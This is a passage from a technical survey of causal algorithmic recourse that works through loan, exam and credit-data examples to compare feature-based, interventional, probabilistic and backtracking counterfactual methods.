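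The formula assumes that no hidden factor affects two features at once and that the designer knows the equations. Karimi and colleagues call this reliance on the true causal model the main limitation of their work. They add that feature-based advice also makes a causal assumption, either that the features do not affect one another or that a person can keep them fixed without effort.

### When feature-based advice works

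Karimi and colleagues prove when feature-based advice works as intended. Suppose a person changes exactly the features that differ between her record and the nearest accepted input. She arrives at that input if and only if none of those features affects a feature she leaves alone. The proof excludes rare cases, such as an effect that occurs only in steps, where a small change in the cause makes no difference. If no feature in the model affects any other, feature-based advice always works.

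In the loan example, no other feature depends on the balance, so adding $5,000 to it produces exactly the input given in the bank's explanation. Raising the salary to $100,000 does not, because it also changes the balance. The applicant still gets the loan, so the condition that no other feature depends on the changed one is necessary for reaching the predicted input but not for changing the decision. When that condition fails, success depends on whether the side effects help or hurt.

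Changing one feature can change another in a way that works against the intended result. Karimi and colleagues describe a farming team that wants a better rice harvest and can choose where to put its paddy field. Temperature may fall by about 1°C for every 100 metres of altitude, so a counterfactual that recommends higher ground but keeps the temperature fixed could lead the team to move the field without improving the harvest.

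The loan applicant could still reach the predicted input by earning $100,000 and keeping her balance at $25,000, but she would have to get rid of the $7,500 she would normally have saved. Feature-based cost is zero for this step because the balance doesn't change. Holding a feature constant can nevertheless take effort, and here it would also harm her.

### Why the best causal action never costs more, and when it seems to

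The solution to the minimal-intervention problem also never has a higher cost than a feasible feature-based action that achieves recourse. By definition, the solution has the lowest cost of all feasible actions that achieve recourse, and the feature-based action is one of them. The result therefore holds for any cost function and any causal model, but it doesn't establish how much lower the cost is, and the two costs may be equal.

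The result depends on the feature-based action still changing the decision after its effects on other features. Otherwise, that action can be smaller than every action that does change the decision. The formal statement requires only that the nearest input receive the other decision, which is too weak because the person's action may not produce that input.

The income-and-spending example from Plečko and colleagues is a case of this kind. The applicant has an income of 1 and spending of 0.5, needs a difference of at least 1, and can act only on her income. A raise of δ also increases her spending by αδ, so she needs

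(1 + δ) − (0.5 + αδ) ≥ 1, or (1 − α)δ ≥ 0.5

If α is below 1, the smallest sufficient raise is 0.5/(1 − α).

| α | Smallest sufficient raise | New income | New spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 or more | none | – | – |

Feature-based advice is the same for every value of α, as given in the first row. With α = 0.5, an applicant who follows it has an income of 1.5 and spending of 0.75, and the lender refuses her again. The best causal action requires twice as large a change as the feature-based one, but only because the feature-based one fails.

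The printed example contains two slips, though the final formula is correct. The raise of 0.5 should take income from 1 to 1.5, not from 0.5 to 1, and the inequality should add αδ to spending where the paper subtracts it. The paper also states that there is no solution when α is 1 or more, which is true only of raises. With α = 1.5, a pay cut of 1 unit would lower spending by 1.5 units and satisfy the lender. Spending would be −1, which is possible here because the scale puts the average at zero. A pay cut would be poor advice, and people may not cut their spending as readily as they increase it.

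Both examples follow the same formula. Suppose a score gives one feature the weight w₁ and another the weight w₂, and each unit added to the first feature adds b units to the second. Adding one unit to the first then changes the score by w₁ + w₂b, which is 1 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.5 for salary and savings and 1 − α for income and spending. Feature-based advice uses only w₁, so it recommends too large a change when the side effect raises the score and too small a change when the side effect lowers it.

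*The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) extends this sum to any number of linearly linked features. It uses a matrix to convert a set of actions into the total change in every feature. The paper assumes that effort grows with the square of each change, which favours spreading the changes over several features. If salary and balance are equally hard to change, the best plan under this assumption adds two dollars directly to the balance for every dollar of raise, because the total effect is 5 for balance and 2.5 for salary. A plan that ignored the link between them would add five dollars to the balance for every dollar of raise.

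### How much cheaper causal advice is

Karimi and colleagues measure the total size of a set of changes by dividing each change by the range of that feature in the data and adding up the results. They report that adding $5,000 to savings is about twice as large a change as a $10,000 raise. In plain dollars it is half as large, so the comparison depends on the ranges.

| Salary range divided by balance range | Feature-based advice | Causal advice |
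|---|---|---|
| below 2 | add $5,000 to balance | add $5,000 to balance |
| between 2 and 5 | add $5,000 to balance | add $10,000 to salary |
| above 5 | add $25,000 to salary | add $10,000 to salary |

The reported cost ratio implies that the salary range in the simulated data was about four times the balance range, which falls in the middle row. If the salary range had been less than twice the balance range, the causal method would have had no advantage. For a person who can change only her salary, the causal method has a clear advantage however the features are scaled, because a $10,000 raise is surely easier to get than a $25,000 one.

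The other demonstration used four features from the 1,000 loan records in the German credit data: sex, age, amount of credit and repayment period. In the causal model, sex and age affect the amount, and the amount affects the period. Karimi and colleagues fitted these links as linear equations. They then trained a logistic regression (which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability) and a decision tree to predict which customers were poor risks.

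One rejected customer, a 32-year-old man, wanted to borrow $1,938 over 24 months. The feature-based recommendation was to be six years older. The causal recommendation was to be one year older and borrow $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period to 22 months. Karimi and colleagues estimated that this would take 42% less effort. Across 50 rejected people, the feature-based actions required on average 39% (±24) more effort than the causal ones for the logistic regression and 65% (±8) more for the decision tree.

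Dividing each change by the feature's range reproduces the 42%. SCI2S, a research group that publishes a description of the data, lists ages from 19 to 75 and amounts from 250 to 18,424. The causal action therefore has a size of 1/56 + 800/18,174 = 0.062, and the feature-based action has a size of 6/56 = 0.107. Dividing by standard deviations would be just as reasonable. OpenML, a data repository, lists these as about 11 years for age and 2,823 for the amount, which would make the causal action only about 30% smaller than the feature-based one.

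Dividing by the ranges makes one year of waiting equivalent to borrowing about $325 less, so borrowing $800 less counts as two and a half years of waiting. A customer who would rather wait five years than borrow $800 less would gain nothing from the causal advice. Nobody asked customers how they weigh the two, and the problem extends beyond this experiment. Kenny, Anzagira and colleagues (2026) report in *An Evaluation of Cost Functions for Algorithmic Recourse* that researchers had not yet seriously benchmarked the cost functions they use, either computationally or with people.

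Growing older is also odd advice. The man will be 33 in a year whatever he does, so the advice amounts to waiting, and his job, savings and debts may change in the meantime. The four-feature model includes none of these.

The data also have severe coding errors in their widely used version, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected release that dates the records to 1973–1975. Nobody can recover a customer's sex from the data, because single men share a code with women who are not single. The amounts are in Deutschmarks and have been transformed in an unknown way that preserved only their order. The man's "$800" is therefore not a real sum in any currency, and a straight line fitted to the transformed amounts may not fit the real ones.

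The experiment did not test whether causal advice works, and a better dataset would not have changed that. The researchers used the same fitted equations to choose the actions and to predict their effects, and no customer acted on the advice. The proof had already shown that no feature-based action that succeeded under those equations could have a lower cost than the causal action. The experiment could show only how large the difference in cost was, for one measure of cost and one assumed causal model.

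### Overriding a feature's causes or adding to them

The interventions so far have been hard ones, which cut a feature off from its causes. This can be unrealistic when a person acts on two linked features. Suppose the loan applicant borrows $2,500 from her family and also gets a raise. A hard intervention fixes her balance at $27,500 whatever she earns, as if she saved none of the raise. She then needs a salary of $87,500, since $87,500 + 5 × $27,500 = $225,000.

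An additive intervention puts the $2,500 on top of whatever the causal equation produces. In the formula, the new value of a feature becomes

xᵢ + δᵢ + fᵢ(new values of its causes) − fᵢ(old values of its causes)

Now a raise of $5,000 is enough. It adds $1,500 to her savings, so her balance is 25,000 + 1,500 + 2,500 = $29,000, and 80,000 + 5 × 29,000 = $225,000. The hard version requires a raise two and a half times as large because it assumes she gives up her saving habit. If she changes only her balance, the two versions give the same result.

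Sometimes the person can choose between a hard intervention, which overrides a feature's usual causes, and one that adds to their effect. The rice farmers could override the effect of altitude on temperature by building a climate-controlled greenhouse. In other cases, the action determines the type of intervention. Injected insulin adds to what the body produces without switching off the body's own regulation, whereas an amputation is a hard intervention. Karimi and colleagues leave the decision to whoever sets up the problem, who has to make it before the search begins. They leave to later work the cases where one real action changes several features directly, as when a new job alters both income and length of employment.

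Mahajan, Tan and Sharma (2019), in *Preserving Causal Constraints in Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers*, had earlier argued that a feature's causes should normally still influence it even when a person changes it. They reasoned that someone can't raise the rent they pay to any level regardless of income. Their method keeps the 2017 formula but changes its distance term. It still measures distance from the factual value for features without known causes, but for other features it measures distance from the average value that the causal equation predicts, given the new values of the causes.

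This penalises unrealistic combinations, but it omits the individual's background term. At a salary of $85,000, the equation predicts an average balance of $25,500. The loan applicant would have $28,000, because she has $2,500 more than is typical for her salary, and the method would penalise that difference. With the feature ranges that the loan example implies, the nearest accepted input it finds is a salary of $90,000 and a balance of $27,000. That is the right answer for a typical saver, but it would mean a raise of $15,000 for this applicant, who needs only $10,000.

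Karimi and colleagues make a similar criticism. They add that the penalty discourages direct action on any feature that has causes. This pushes the search towards features without causes, which are often sensitive, such as birthplace, age and gender. Mahajan and colleagues allow a designer to exempt features that a person can change independently, but Karimi and colleagues reply that the method would still return an input rather than an action.

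The earlier method has the advantage of being able to use partial knowledge, such as the rule that more education takes time and so makes a person older. Mahajan and colleagues tested it against CEM, a method that looks for counterfactuals resembling the training data. Both always changed the model's decision. But CEM's score for respecting the causal rules was zero on a small invented dataset and around 40% on two others, about grape quality and incomes. The causal methods did better on all three. The researchers had selected the income records so that older people tended to earn less, so resembling the data conflicted with the rule that nobody gets younger. The result shows that a counterfactual can look like real cases and still describe an impossible change, but not how often that happens with ordinary data.

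### What a person can act on

If features do not affect one another, a feature that a person cannot act on never changes. Causal links make it necessary to distinguish three kinds:

- Immutable features, such as race, cannot change at all.
- Mutable but non-actionable features, such as a credit score, change only through their causes.
- Actionable features, such as a bank balance, are ones that the person can change directly.

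A causal search may not change the credit score directly, but the score may change in response to salary or savings. If a feature is immutable, the search also may not change any of its causes in the model, because the equations would then change the feature itself. In an example from Karimi and colleagues, treating race as immutable makes birthplace immutable too.

Actionable features can come with conditions. Age can only rise, a person on a temporary visa may be unable to apply for credit, and a patient may need to lower their blood pressure before heart surgery. These conditions limit what someone can do, whereas plausibility is about whether the resulting profile is realistic. Many people may have the applicant's income and a better credit score, but she may still have no direct way to raise her own.

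The categories are easy to confuse. Avasarala and colleagues give some features an infinite cost and label them all immutable. In one of their experiments, savings had an infinite cost but still changed substantially, because the recommended actions on other features affected it. By the definitions above, savings was mutable but non-actionable. Researchers also classify the same feature differently. The German credit demonstration treated the repayment period as something the customer could not choose, while *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (Budde, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) treats it as actionable in simulated loan data modelled on the same records.

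Budde and colleagues argue that the classification should depend on the individual. One person can increase their savings by selling possessions, while another can do so only by earning more. In their simulated data, people could in principle act on four features: income, savings, loan amount and repayment period. The researchers ran an exhaustive search using the true causal equations and accepted only results at least as plausible as the person's original record. The search found a successful action for 96% of people who could act on all four features, 80% of those who could act on three, 54% of those who could act on two and 22% of those who could act on one.

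The researchers randomly chose which features each simulated person could act on, so these percentages are not estimates for real applicants. The plausibility requirement also lowered the percentages, though the pattern was similar without it. Over the same range, the average cost of a successful action rose only from 0.057 to 0.077. That average excludes everyone for whom the search found no successful action, so a study that compared only costs would miss most of the effect.

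## The repeated exam: what a causal diagram cannot predict about one person

The loan calculations gave each applicant a definite answer because someone had supplied the equations linking the features. Researchers are more likely to have only the causal diagram, a drawing with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, and data on many people. These can be enough to predict an action's average effect, but Plečko and colleagues show that they are not enough to predict its effect on one person. They also show that even the exact equations do not determine what happens when the same person applies again.

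### Two models that no data can tell apart

Suppose a person can change a yes-or-no feature X from 0 to 1. X affects another feature, W, and a lender accepts everyone whose W is at least 1. Half of all people have X = 1. The background term U follows a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Plečko and colleagues compare two models:

- In the additive model, W = X + U for everyone.
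- In the reversing model, W = U for people with X = 0, and W = 1 − U for people with X = 1.

Because the bell curve is symmetric, 1 + U and 1 − U have the same distribution. In both models, W is centred on 0 among people with X = 0 and on 1 among people with X = 1, with the same spread. An experiment that set X to 1 for everyone would also give the same distribution of W in both.

Now take a refused applicant with X = 0 and W = 0.5. Both models imply that her U is 0.5. If she changes X to 1, her W rises to 1.5 in the additive model, and the lender accepts her. In the reversing model, W stays at 0.5, and the lender refuses her again. We could not determine which prediction is correct by collecting more data of either kind.

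The models differ on who benefits and how many people do. With X = 0, the lender accepts 16% of people and refuses 84%. With X = 1, it accepts 50%. In the additive model, the original 16% would still be accepted after X changes, so the other 34 points come from people the lender had refused. These are the 41% of refused people who came closest to acceptance, with W between 0 and 1. In the reversing model, the original 16% would all be refused, so all 50 points come from people the lender had refused. They make up the 59% of that group who were furthest from acceptance, with W at 0 or below.

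### Where the person's own record enters the calculation

Plečko and colleagues give an example with four yes-or-no features where replacing the counterfactual question with one about interventions leads to the wrong answer. The replacement question is this: of the people for whom someone carried out this action, how many of those who resemble the applicant did the lender accept?

The lender accepts anyone with at least three of the four features. V₁ might stand for enrolling on a course and V₃ for passing it, so V₃ is 1 only if V₁ and a background term, U₃, are both 1. V₄ is 1 if either V₂ or its own background term is 1. Each background term is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The applicant has none of the four features, and the advice is to set V₁ and V₄ to 1. That gives her two features, so the decision depends on V₃.

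The interventional query concerns people who have V₁ and V₄ set to 1 and who match the applicant on the other two features, V₂ = 0 and V₃ = 0. These people enrolled and failed. Exactly two of their features equal 1, so their probability of acceptance is 0. But the applicant never enrolled, so her V₃ = 0 is no evidence about whether she would pass. Her U₃ is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the counterfactual probability is 1/2. The interventional query treats her V₃ = 0, which was observed before the action, as if it were a result of the action.

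Leaving V₃ out of the comparison would give 1/2 here, but only because V₃ was uninformative in her case. If she had enrolled before and failed, V₃ would have been much more informative about her. Dropping every feature that the action affects makes the calculation possible, but it also makes the advice less specific to the person.

### A student who sits the exam twice

Pearl's three-step method computes what would have happened to a person with the same background. Recourse happens later, and by then part of the background has usually changed. Plečko and colleagues illustrate this with a student who fails an exam without having gone to the teaching assistants' office hours. The university advises her to attend them and resit in two weeks. The pass mark is 1 and stays the same, and every score follows the equation

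score := X + 2 × ability − stress + sleep

X is 1 for students who attend office hours and 0 for the rest. Ability, stress and sleep are unobserved, and each follows a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The student has ability 1, stress 1 and sleep −1, so she scored 0 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 0.

With the same background, office hours would have raised her score to exactly 1, and she would have passed. At the resit, however, only her ability is the same. Her stress and sleep in the two weeks before it are new draws. Her new score is therefore 1 + 2 − stress + sleep, which has an average of 3 and a variance of 2. The pass mark lies 2/√2 = 1.41 standard deviations below that average, so she passes with a probability of about 0.92. (The paper prints 0.76 because it counts her ability once instead of twice.)

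The university doesn't know her ability, only that she scored 0 without office hours. Across all students, ability accounts for 4 of the 6 units of background variance, and stress and sleep for 1 each, so on average two-thirds of a student's distance from the mean carries over to the next attempt. A score of 0 is the mean without office hours, so students who scored 0 average 1 on the resit after attending them, with a variance of 10/3, and half of them pass. Among these students, one with ability 0 and ordinary stress and sleep has a 50% chance of passing, while one with ability −1 who had slept well and felt calm the first time has only an 8% chance.

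The same equation gives the chances for other first scores, including for students who resit without taking the advice.

| First score, without office hours | Score with office hours and the same background | Chance of passing the resit with office hours | Chance of passing the resit without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 (pass) | 57% | 36% |
| 0 | 1 (pass) | 50% | 29% |
| −1 | 0 (fail) | 36% | 18% |

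The classical counterfactual overstates certainty in every row. It also implies that a student who ignores the advice would get the same score again, but 29% of those who scored 0 would pass anyway. If a university judged its advice by the pass rate among students who followed it, it would credit office hours with some passes that came from better sleep.

Plečko and colleagues therefore redefine the recourse problem as finding the least demanding action that gives the person a chosen probability of success or better on the second attempt, given everything observed about them on the first. With a threshold of 90%, office hours would be good enough advice for this student if the university knew her ability, but not if it knew only her score.

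### When old data can predict the second attempt

Data from first attempts can help predict second ones only if the circumstances of both are alike. Plečko and colleagues call the required condition post-recourse stability. It has two parts:

- Features that the action does not affect keep their background terms.
- For features that it does affect, the lasting part of the background stays the same, and the changeable part comes from the same distribution as before, given the lasting part.

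The exam meets this condition if stress and sleep before a resit vary as they did before the first exam. In that case, if everyone resat after attending office hours, their scores would average 1, exactly like the first-attempt scores of students who attended. The university could get the distribution of those first-attempt scores from its existing records.

Stability fails if resits are more stressful. If average stress were one standard deviation higher before a resit and average sleep one standard deviation lower, the scores would average −1 instead of 1. The chance of passing after office hours would fall from 50% to 14% for a student known only to have scored 0, and from 92% to 50% for the student whose ability is 1. Practice can also violate stability by raising scores, because people often do better on a standardised test the second time, and neither effect appears in first-attempt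 data.

Even with stability, the old data give only the distribution for a group. Plečko and colleagues use a person's rank in her old group to predict where she will fall within it. The student's score of 0 puts her in the middle of those who did not attend office hours. A copula, a formula for how two sets of ranks are related, then gives the probability of each new rank. They use a standard one, Frank's copula, and describe the strength of the relation with Kendall's τ, which is the probability that two people keep their order minus the probability that they swap places. At τ = 1 everyone keeps the same rank, at 0 the old rank does not help predict the new one, and at −1 the order reverses. In the exam τ is about 0.46, so about 73% of pairs keep their order.

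(The paper states that a person's expected new rank equals the old one whenever τ is between 0 and 1. That is possible only at τ = 1. Otherwise people near the top or bottom move towards the middle on average, as the exam scores do.)

The additive and reversing models differ in this respect. The refused applicant's W of 0.5 is higher than that of 69% of people with X = 0. In the additive model she would have the same rank among people with X = 1, so τ is 1. In the reversing model she would be above only 31% of them, and τ is −1. A lender's records of a million applicants who each appear once fit every value of τ equally well, because they give only one rank per applicant.

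The procedure therefore takes τ as an input:

1. Learn from ordinary data how each feature is distributed for given values of its causes.
2. Find the person's rank on each feature that the action affects.
3. Draw many possible new ranks from the copula.
4. Turn these ranks into feature values, in causal order, using the new values of the causes.
5. Run the decision model on each result and count how often it accepts.

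Repeating this with several values of τ shows how much the advice depends on τ, which is unknown. If an action succeeds nine times in ten at every plausible value, a lender can recommend it without knowing the true one.

A lender that keeps records of people before and after they act can estimate τ. But only refused people have a reason to act, so their ranks are not typical of all applicants. Plečko and colleagues correct for this, but they assume that who acts depends only on observed features. If those who follow the advice are the most determined applicants, and the data don't include determination, the method will overestimate how much the advice would help the others.

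With enough of these paired records, the method needs neither the copula nor stability, because it can predict a feature's new value directly from its old value and the old and new values of its causes. Plečko and colleagues prove that in a linear model, knowing the old value reduces the unexplained variance from σ² to (1 − ρ²)σ², where ρ is the correlation between a person's two background terms. In the exam ρ is 2/3, so knowing the first score lowers the variance of the second from 6 to 10/3.

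### Tests on home-equity credit

Plečko and colleagues tried the methods on records of 10,459 people who had applied for a home-equity line of credit, a loan secured on the value of a home. They trained a random forest to predict who was a good risk, kept the ten most important features and sorted them into five ordered groups. They assumed each group affects all the later ones.

Their example action raised the share of an applicant's credit accounts that had never been in arrears to 85% and lowered the revolving credit balance to 20% of the limit. They applied it to refused applicants with less than 70% on the first feature and more than 50% on the second, and drew 100 possible outcomes per person at each τ value (0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1). The outcomes spread out as τ fell, as the method implies. Nobody could tell from the real data which spread was correct, because each applicant appears in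 them only once.

The action is also hard to carry out. Missed payments stay in a person's history, so someone with 20 accounts, 13 of them without a missed payment, would have to open 27 more and never miss a payment on them to reach 85%. In the assumed diagram, the number of accounts is a cause of that percentage, not an effect, so the simulation would leave that number at 20.

The researchers simulated before-and-after records for the methods that need them, using equations fitted to a smaller set of the features. In one version, ranks followed Frank's copula with τ = 2/3. In the other, everyone's new rank was at least as high as the old one, which violates stability. They repeated a statistical test of the copula 100 times, each time with 5,000 ordinary records and 500 paired ones. The test behaved correctly when the copula was right and usually detected the problem when it was wrong.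 In the version without stability, predictions for 50 test applicants were most accurate when they used the old values directly. Predictions that ignored the old values were second, and those based on the copula were least accurate.

These results show that the methods recover patterns the researchers put into the data. No applicant carried out an action, and the results don't show whether real borrowers' ranks persist in a way that any simple copula describes, or whether the assumed diagram is right.

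### Probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

An earlier approach accepts that the individual answer is out of reach and reports probabilities for groups of similar people. Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi (2021), in *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals*, present a system named LEWIS, after the philosopher. It gives each feature two main scores:

- The sufficiency score is the probability that people refused with a lower value of the feature would have been accepted with a higher one.
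- The necessity score is the probability that people accepted with the higher value would have been refused with the lower one.

In one example, a refused applicant called Maeve has a sufficiency score of 28% for loan purpose, so she would have had a 28% chance of approval if the loan had been for furniture. An accepted applicant, Irrfan, has a necessity score of 53% for credit history, so he would have had a 53% chance of refusal if his history had been worse.

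A causal diagram and data usually limit these scores to a range. In the example with X and W, the sufficiency score of X lies between 41% and 59%, and the additive and reversing models are the two extremes. To get a single number, Galhotra and colleagues assume monotonicity: raising the feature never turns an acceptance into a refusal. If nothing else affects both the feature and the decision, the sufficiency score is then

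(acceptance rate at the higher value − rate at the lower value) / (1 − rate at the lower value)

For X this is (0.50 − 0.16)/0.84, or 41%, as in the additive model. If the reversing model were true, LEWIS would understate the share of refused people who benefit. It could not overstate the share through this kind of error, because the formula gives the lowest value in the range. That is less reassuring for an individual, because different people benefit in the two models.

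To give recourse, LEWIS looks for the action that takes the least effort among those whose sufficiency score reaches a chosen level. If the lender accepts 20% of people like the applicant and the level is 90%, the action must move her into a group with an acceptance rate of at least 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 92%. The search compares people only on the features they can act on and those that the actions don't affect. An applicant who just missed the threshold can therefore get the same probability as one who missed it by a lot, if they differ only in features further down the causal chain.

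Galhotra and colleagues tested the search on 1,000 refused cases from an invented loan dataset. Every recommended action reached the required 90% with the least possible effort. *Feature Attribution and Recourse via Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals* (2021), a shorter paper on the same system, reports that the advice requiring the least effort was to improve credit history alone, because this improved other features too. The non-causal integer program of Ustun and colleagues recommended improving several features, such as savings, housing and credit limit. When Galhotra and colleagues broke monotonicity, the scores stayed within 5% of the true values as long as raising the feature would have caused fewer than a quarter of the accepted people to be refused, whereas in the reversing model it would cause all of them to be refused.

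If the user has no causal diagram, LEWIS compares acceptance rates among otherwise similar people, and a hidden common cause can distort this comparison. LEWIS also assumes that background factors, including luck, stay fixed, so its scores don't predict the result of a second attempt. Among students who failed the exam without office hours, the sufficiency score of attending is 24%, but 34% would pass a resit after attending. The second figure is higher because some of these students were unlucky the first time.

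### When the diagram itself is uncertain

Plečko and colleagues take the causal diagram as given, and so does LEWIS for its causal claims. Data alone often narrow the possibilities only to a set of diagrams that imply the same statistical relationships but differ in the direction of some arrows. Li, Sinnott and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity*, look for actions that work in all or most of these diagrams.

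Their opening example is a mortgage applicant. The data can't show whether savings reduce debt or debt prevents saving. In a simplified version with invented numbers, the lender requires savings minus debt to be at least 3, the applicant's savings and debt are both 0 on a standardised scale, and the correlation between them is −0.5. If savings reduce debt, raising savings by 2 also lowers debt by 1, which is enough. If debt prevents saving, the same action leaves debt unchanged and she is 1 short. The smallest sufficient change in that case is to cut debt by 2, which fails if savings reduce debt. Raising savings by 1.5 and cutting debt by 1.5 works either way, but requires a total change of 3 instead of 2.

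Li and colleagues fit equations to the same data for each candidate diagram, using Gaussian processes, which produce flexible curves and estimates of their uncertainty. An action passes for a diagram if the model's average predicted score, minus two standard deviations, is at least 0.5, the threshold for acceptance. The worst-case method returns the smallest action it can find that passes for every diagram. The weighted method gives each diagram a weight and requires the action to pass for diagrams that make up a chosen share of the total weight. Both methods keep the person's background fixed and add it to the effect of the causes, so they rule out cases like the reversing model or the student's fresh draw of stress and sleep.

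Sometimes no action can satisfy the worst-case method. For example, a person may be able to change only one feature, which one diagram treats as a cause of the feature the lender looks at and another treats as an effect. If it is an effect, changing it won't alter the lender's decision. Li and colleagues built a case with 20 features in which such obstacles add up. With 15 candidate diagrams, the worst-case method found an action for all 100 people. Adding five more diagrams, one at a time, reduced that number to 95, 66, 38, 9 and then 0. When an action had to work in only 80% of the 20 diagrams, the method found one for 95 people. Li and colleagues chose the lender's model and the order of the diagrams to produce this decline, so the case shows that it can happen but not how often it does.

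In the main experiments, they fitted the equations to 128 simulated records and searched for actions for 1,000 refused people in each setting. Because they had generated the data, they could check which actions really changed the decision. The table compares both methods with a search that uses one candidate diagram picked at random.

| Setting | One random diagram | All diagrams must agree | A share must agree |
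|---|---|---|---|
| 3 features, 6 diagrams | 945 offered, 557 succeed | 906 offered, 896 succeed | 925 offered, 882 succeed (80% share) |
| 20 features, 20 diagrams | 433 offered, 181 succeed | 341 offered, 251 succeed | 436 offered, 184 succeed (80% share) |
| Loan, 8 diagrams, no direct action on savings | 143 offered, 121 succeed | 19 offered, 17 succeed | 202 offered, 186 succeed (50% share) |

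Both methods are far better than trusting one diagram when there are three features, but only the worst-case method is far better when there are 20 features. The 80% rule lets an action fail in four of the 20 diagrams, and the true diagram can be among those four. Among people who got an action from both methods, the worst-case actions had a higher average cost, 2.23 against 1.72. Every worst-case action succeeded in separate tests with exact equations, so the 90 failures here probably come from errors in the fitted equations.

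In the loan setting, the worst-case method left almost everyone without advice. Income affects savings in four of the eight diagrams, and savings affect income in the other four. The number of people with an action dropped from 202 to 31 when five diagrams had to agree instead of four. This suggests that most of the advice relied on higher income leading to higher savings, which it did in the simulation. When people could also act on savings directly, the worst-case method found an action for 922 of the 1,000 people, so the available actions mattered more here than the number of possible diagrams.

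Wrong weights can do harm. In another test with 500 people and 20 features, equal weights and an 80% requirement produced 205 actions, of which 162 succeeded. Putting 80% of the weight on a diagram deliberately chosen as wrong and too optimistic produced 258 actions, of which only 38 succeeded.

Checking actions against the fitted models does not reveal these failures either. In the main 20-feature experiment, all 436 actions from the weighted method passed a second check with fresh draws from those models, but only 184 changed the decision under the true equations. A lender doesn't have the true equations, so it would see only that all 436 passed.

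## Backtracking counterfactuals: keeping the causal links and changing the background

The causal methods described so far intervene on a feature by overriding its equation or adding to it. Von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022), in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, leave every equation intact and ask which background terms would have had to differ for the outcome to be different.

A firing squad example illustrates the two approaches. A court orders an execution, the captain signals, riflemen A and B both shoot, and the prisoner dies. The question is what would have happened if A had not shot. The interventional answer assumes that something stopped A alone, such as a jammed rifle, so B would still have shot and the prisoner would still be dead. The backtracking answer assumes that all the causal equations still hold. In that case, A could have failed to shoot only if the captain had not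 signaled, which could have happened only if the court had not ordered the execution. B would not have shot either, and the prisoner would be alive.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues regard both answers as legitimate and cite psychological experiments in which people switched between them. People were more likely to backtrack when asked about the causes of the imagined event, and most did not backtrack when asked about its effects.

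### The backtracking conditional

Many different backgrounds can usually produce the same imagined event, so the method needs a way to compare them. The backtracking conditional, written P(u\*|u), gives the probability of each alternative background u\* for a person whose actual background is u. A common choice is a bell curve centred on u, which makes small changes more probable than large ones. The computation has three steps:

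1. List all pairs of an actual background u and an alternative u\*, and weight each pair by P(u) × P(u\*|u). Discard the pairs where u does not produce the facts or u\* does not produce the imagined event, then rescale the remaining weights so that they add up to 1.
2. For each u\*, add up the weights of the pairs that contain it.
3. Put each u\* through the unchanged equations to get the features it produces.

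This gives a probability distribution over features. To explain a decision, von Kügelgen and colleagues propose using the most probable features in that distribution. There is no answer when no background produces the event. For example, if an equation makes two features always equal, only an intervention can make them differ.

### The loan applicant's answer

The refused applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 was $25,000 short of the bank's threshold. Nothing in the model affects salary, so its background term is the salary itself. The background term for her balance, called the savings term here, is $2,500. Each extra dollar in the salary term adds $2.50 to the bank's total, and each extra dollar in the savings term adds $5.

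Suppose the backtracking conditional is an independent bell curve for each term, with a standard deviation of about $31,600 for salary and $2,500 for savings. If a and b are the changes in the two terms, the most probable change that wins approval is the one that minimises

(a / 31,600)² + (b / 2,500)², subject to 2.5a + 5b = 25,000

At the minimum, each change is proportional to the term's weight in the bank's total times its squared standard deviation, so a is about 80 times b. The constraint becomes 205b = 25,000, which makes b about $122 and a about $9,760. Her salary would have been about $84,760 and her balance about $28,050.

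The table compares this with the earlier answers. Its last column gives the square root of the sum above, computed from the background terms that would produce each result.

| Answer | Salary | Balance | Savings term | Distance in background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-based, raising the balance | $75,000 | $30,000 | $7,500 | 2.00 |
| Feature-based, raising the salary | $100,000 | $25,000 | −$5,000 | 3.10 |
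| Intervention on salary | $85,000 | $28,000 | $2,500 | 0.316 |
| Backtracking | $84,760 | $28,050 | $2,620 | 0.313 |

The feature-based answers are improbable because they require a large change in the savings term, which varies little. Backtracking and intervention give almost the same answer because salary has no causes in this model, so setting it from outside has the same result as changing its background term.

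Interventional and backtracking counterfactuals disagree when the question starts from an effect. Suppose we ask what would have been true if her balance had been $30,000. Intervening on the balance leaves her salary at $75,000. Backtracking gives a salary of about $90,600, because a higher salary is the most probable reason for a higher balance. That is a reasonable inference about her circumstances, but saving another $5,000 would not raise her salary.

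The answer also depends heavily on the conditional. If the two background terms have equal standard deviations, the most probable salary is $77,000 and the balance $29,600. The conditional cannot be chosen from data, because records show how background terms vary between people, not how one person's terms might have been different.

De Aguas and Jullum (2026), in *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals*, separate this choice from the choice of which background terms may change at all, a set they call the scope. For the loan applicant, a scope containing only the savings term gives the feature-based answer, a balance of $30,000, and a scope containing only the salary term gives the interventional answer, a salary of $85,000. One framework can therefore produce all three kinds of answer, and the designer's choice of scope determines which one the applicant receives.

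De Aguas and Jullum varied which background terms could change, using Adult census records for 200 people whom a model had predicted to earn $50,000 or less. They fitted the causal equations with random forests. When the new terms did not depend on the old ones, an average of 7.6% of the alternatives led to the higher-income prediction if only the education term could change, and 8.9% if every term could. When the new terms had to stay close to the old ones (a correlation of 0.9), the figures were 3.2% and 5.1%, respectively.

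Other features can still change under a narrow scope. When only the education term was free to change, working hours still increased in about 77% of the successful alternatives and occupation changed in about 63%, because the equations propagated the effects of education to other features.

In the loan example, the facts determine the applicant's background exactly. If her balance depended on the square of a background term, a positive and a negative value would fit the facts equally well. In *Transporting the Past*, Liu, Fatemi and Sra (2026) handle such cases by moving each possible background to the nearest one that produces the imagined event. In one of their invented examples, this gave two equally probable outcomes, but only one remained when they also required the new background terms to be statistically independent.

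### Whether the nearest-input method is a special case

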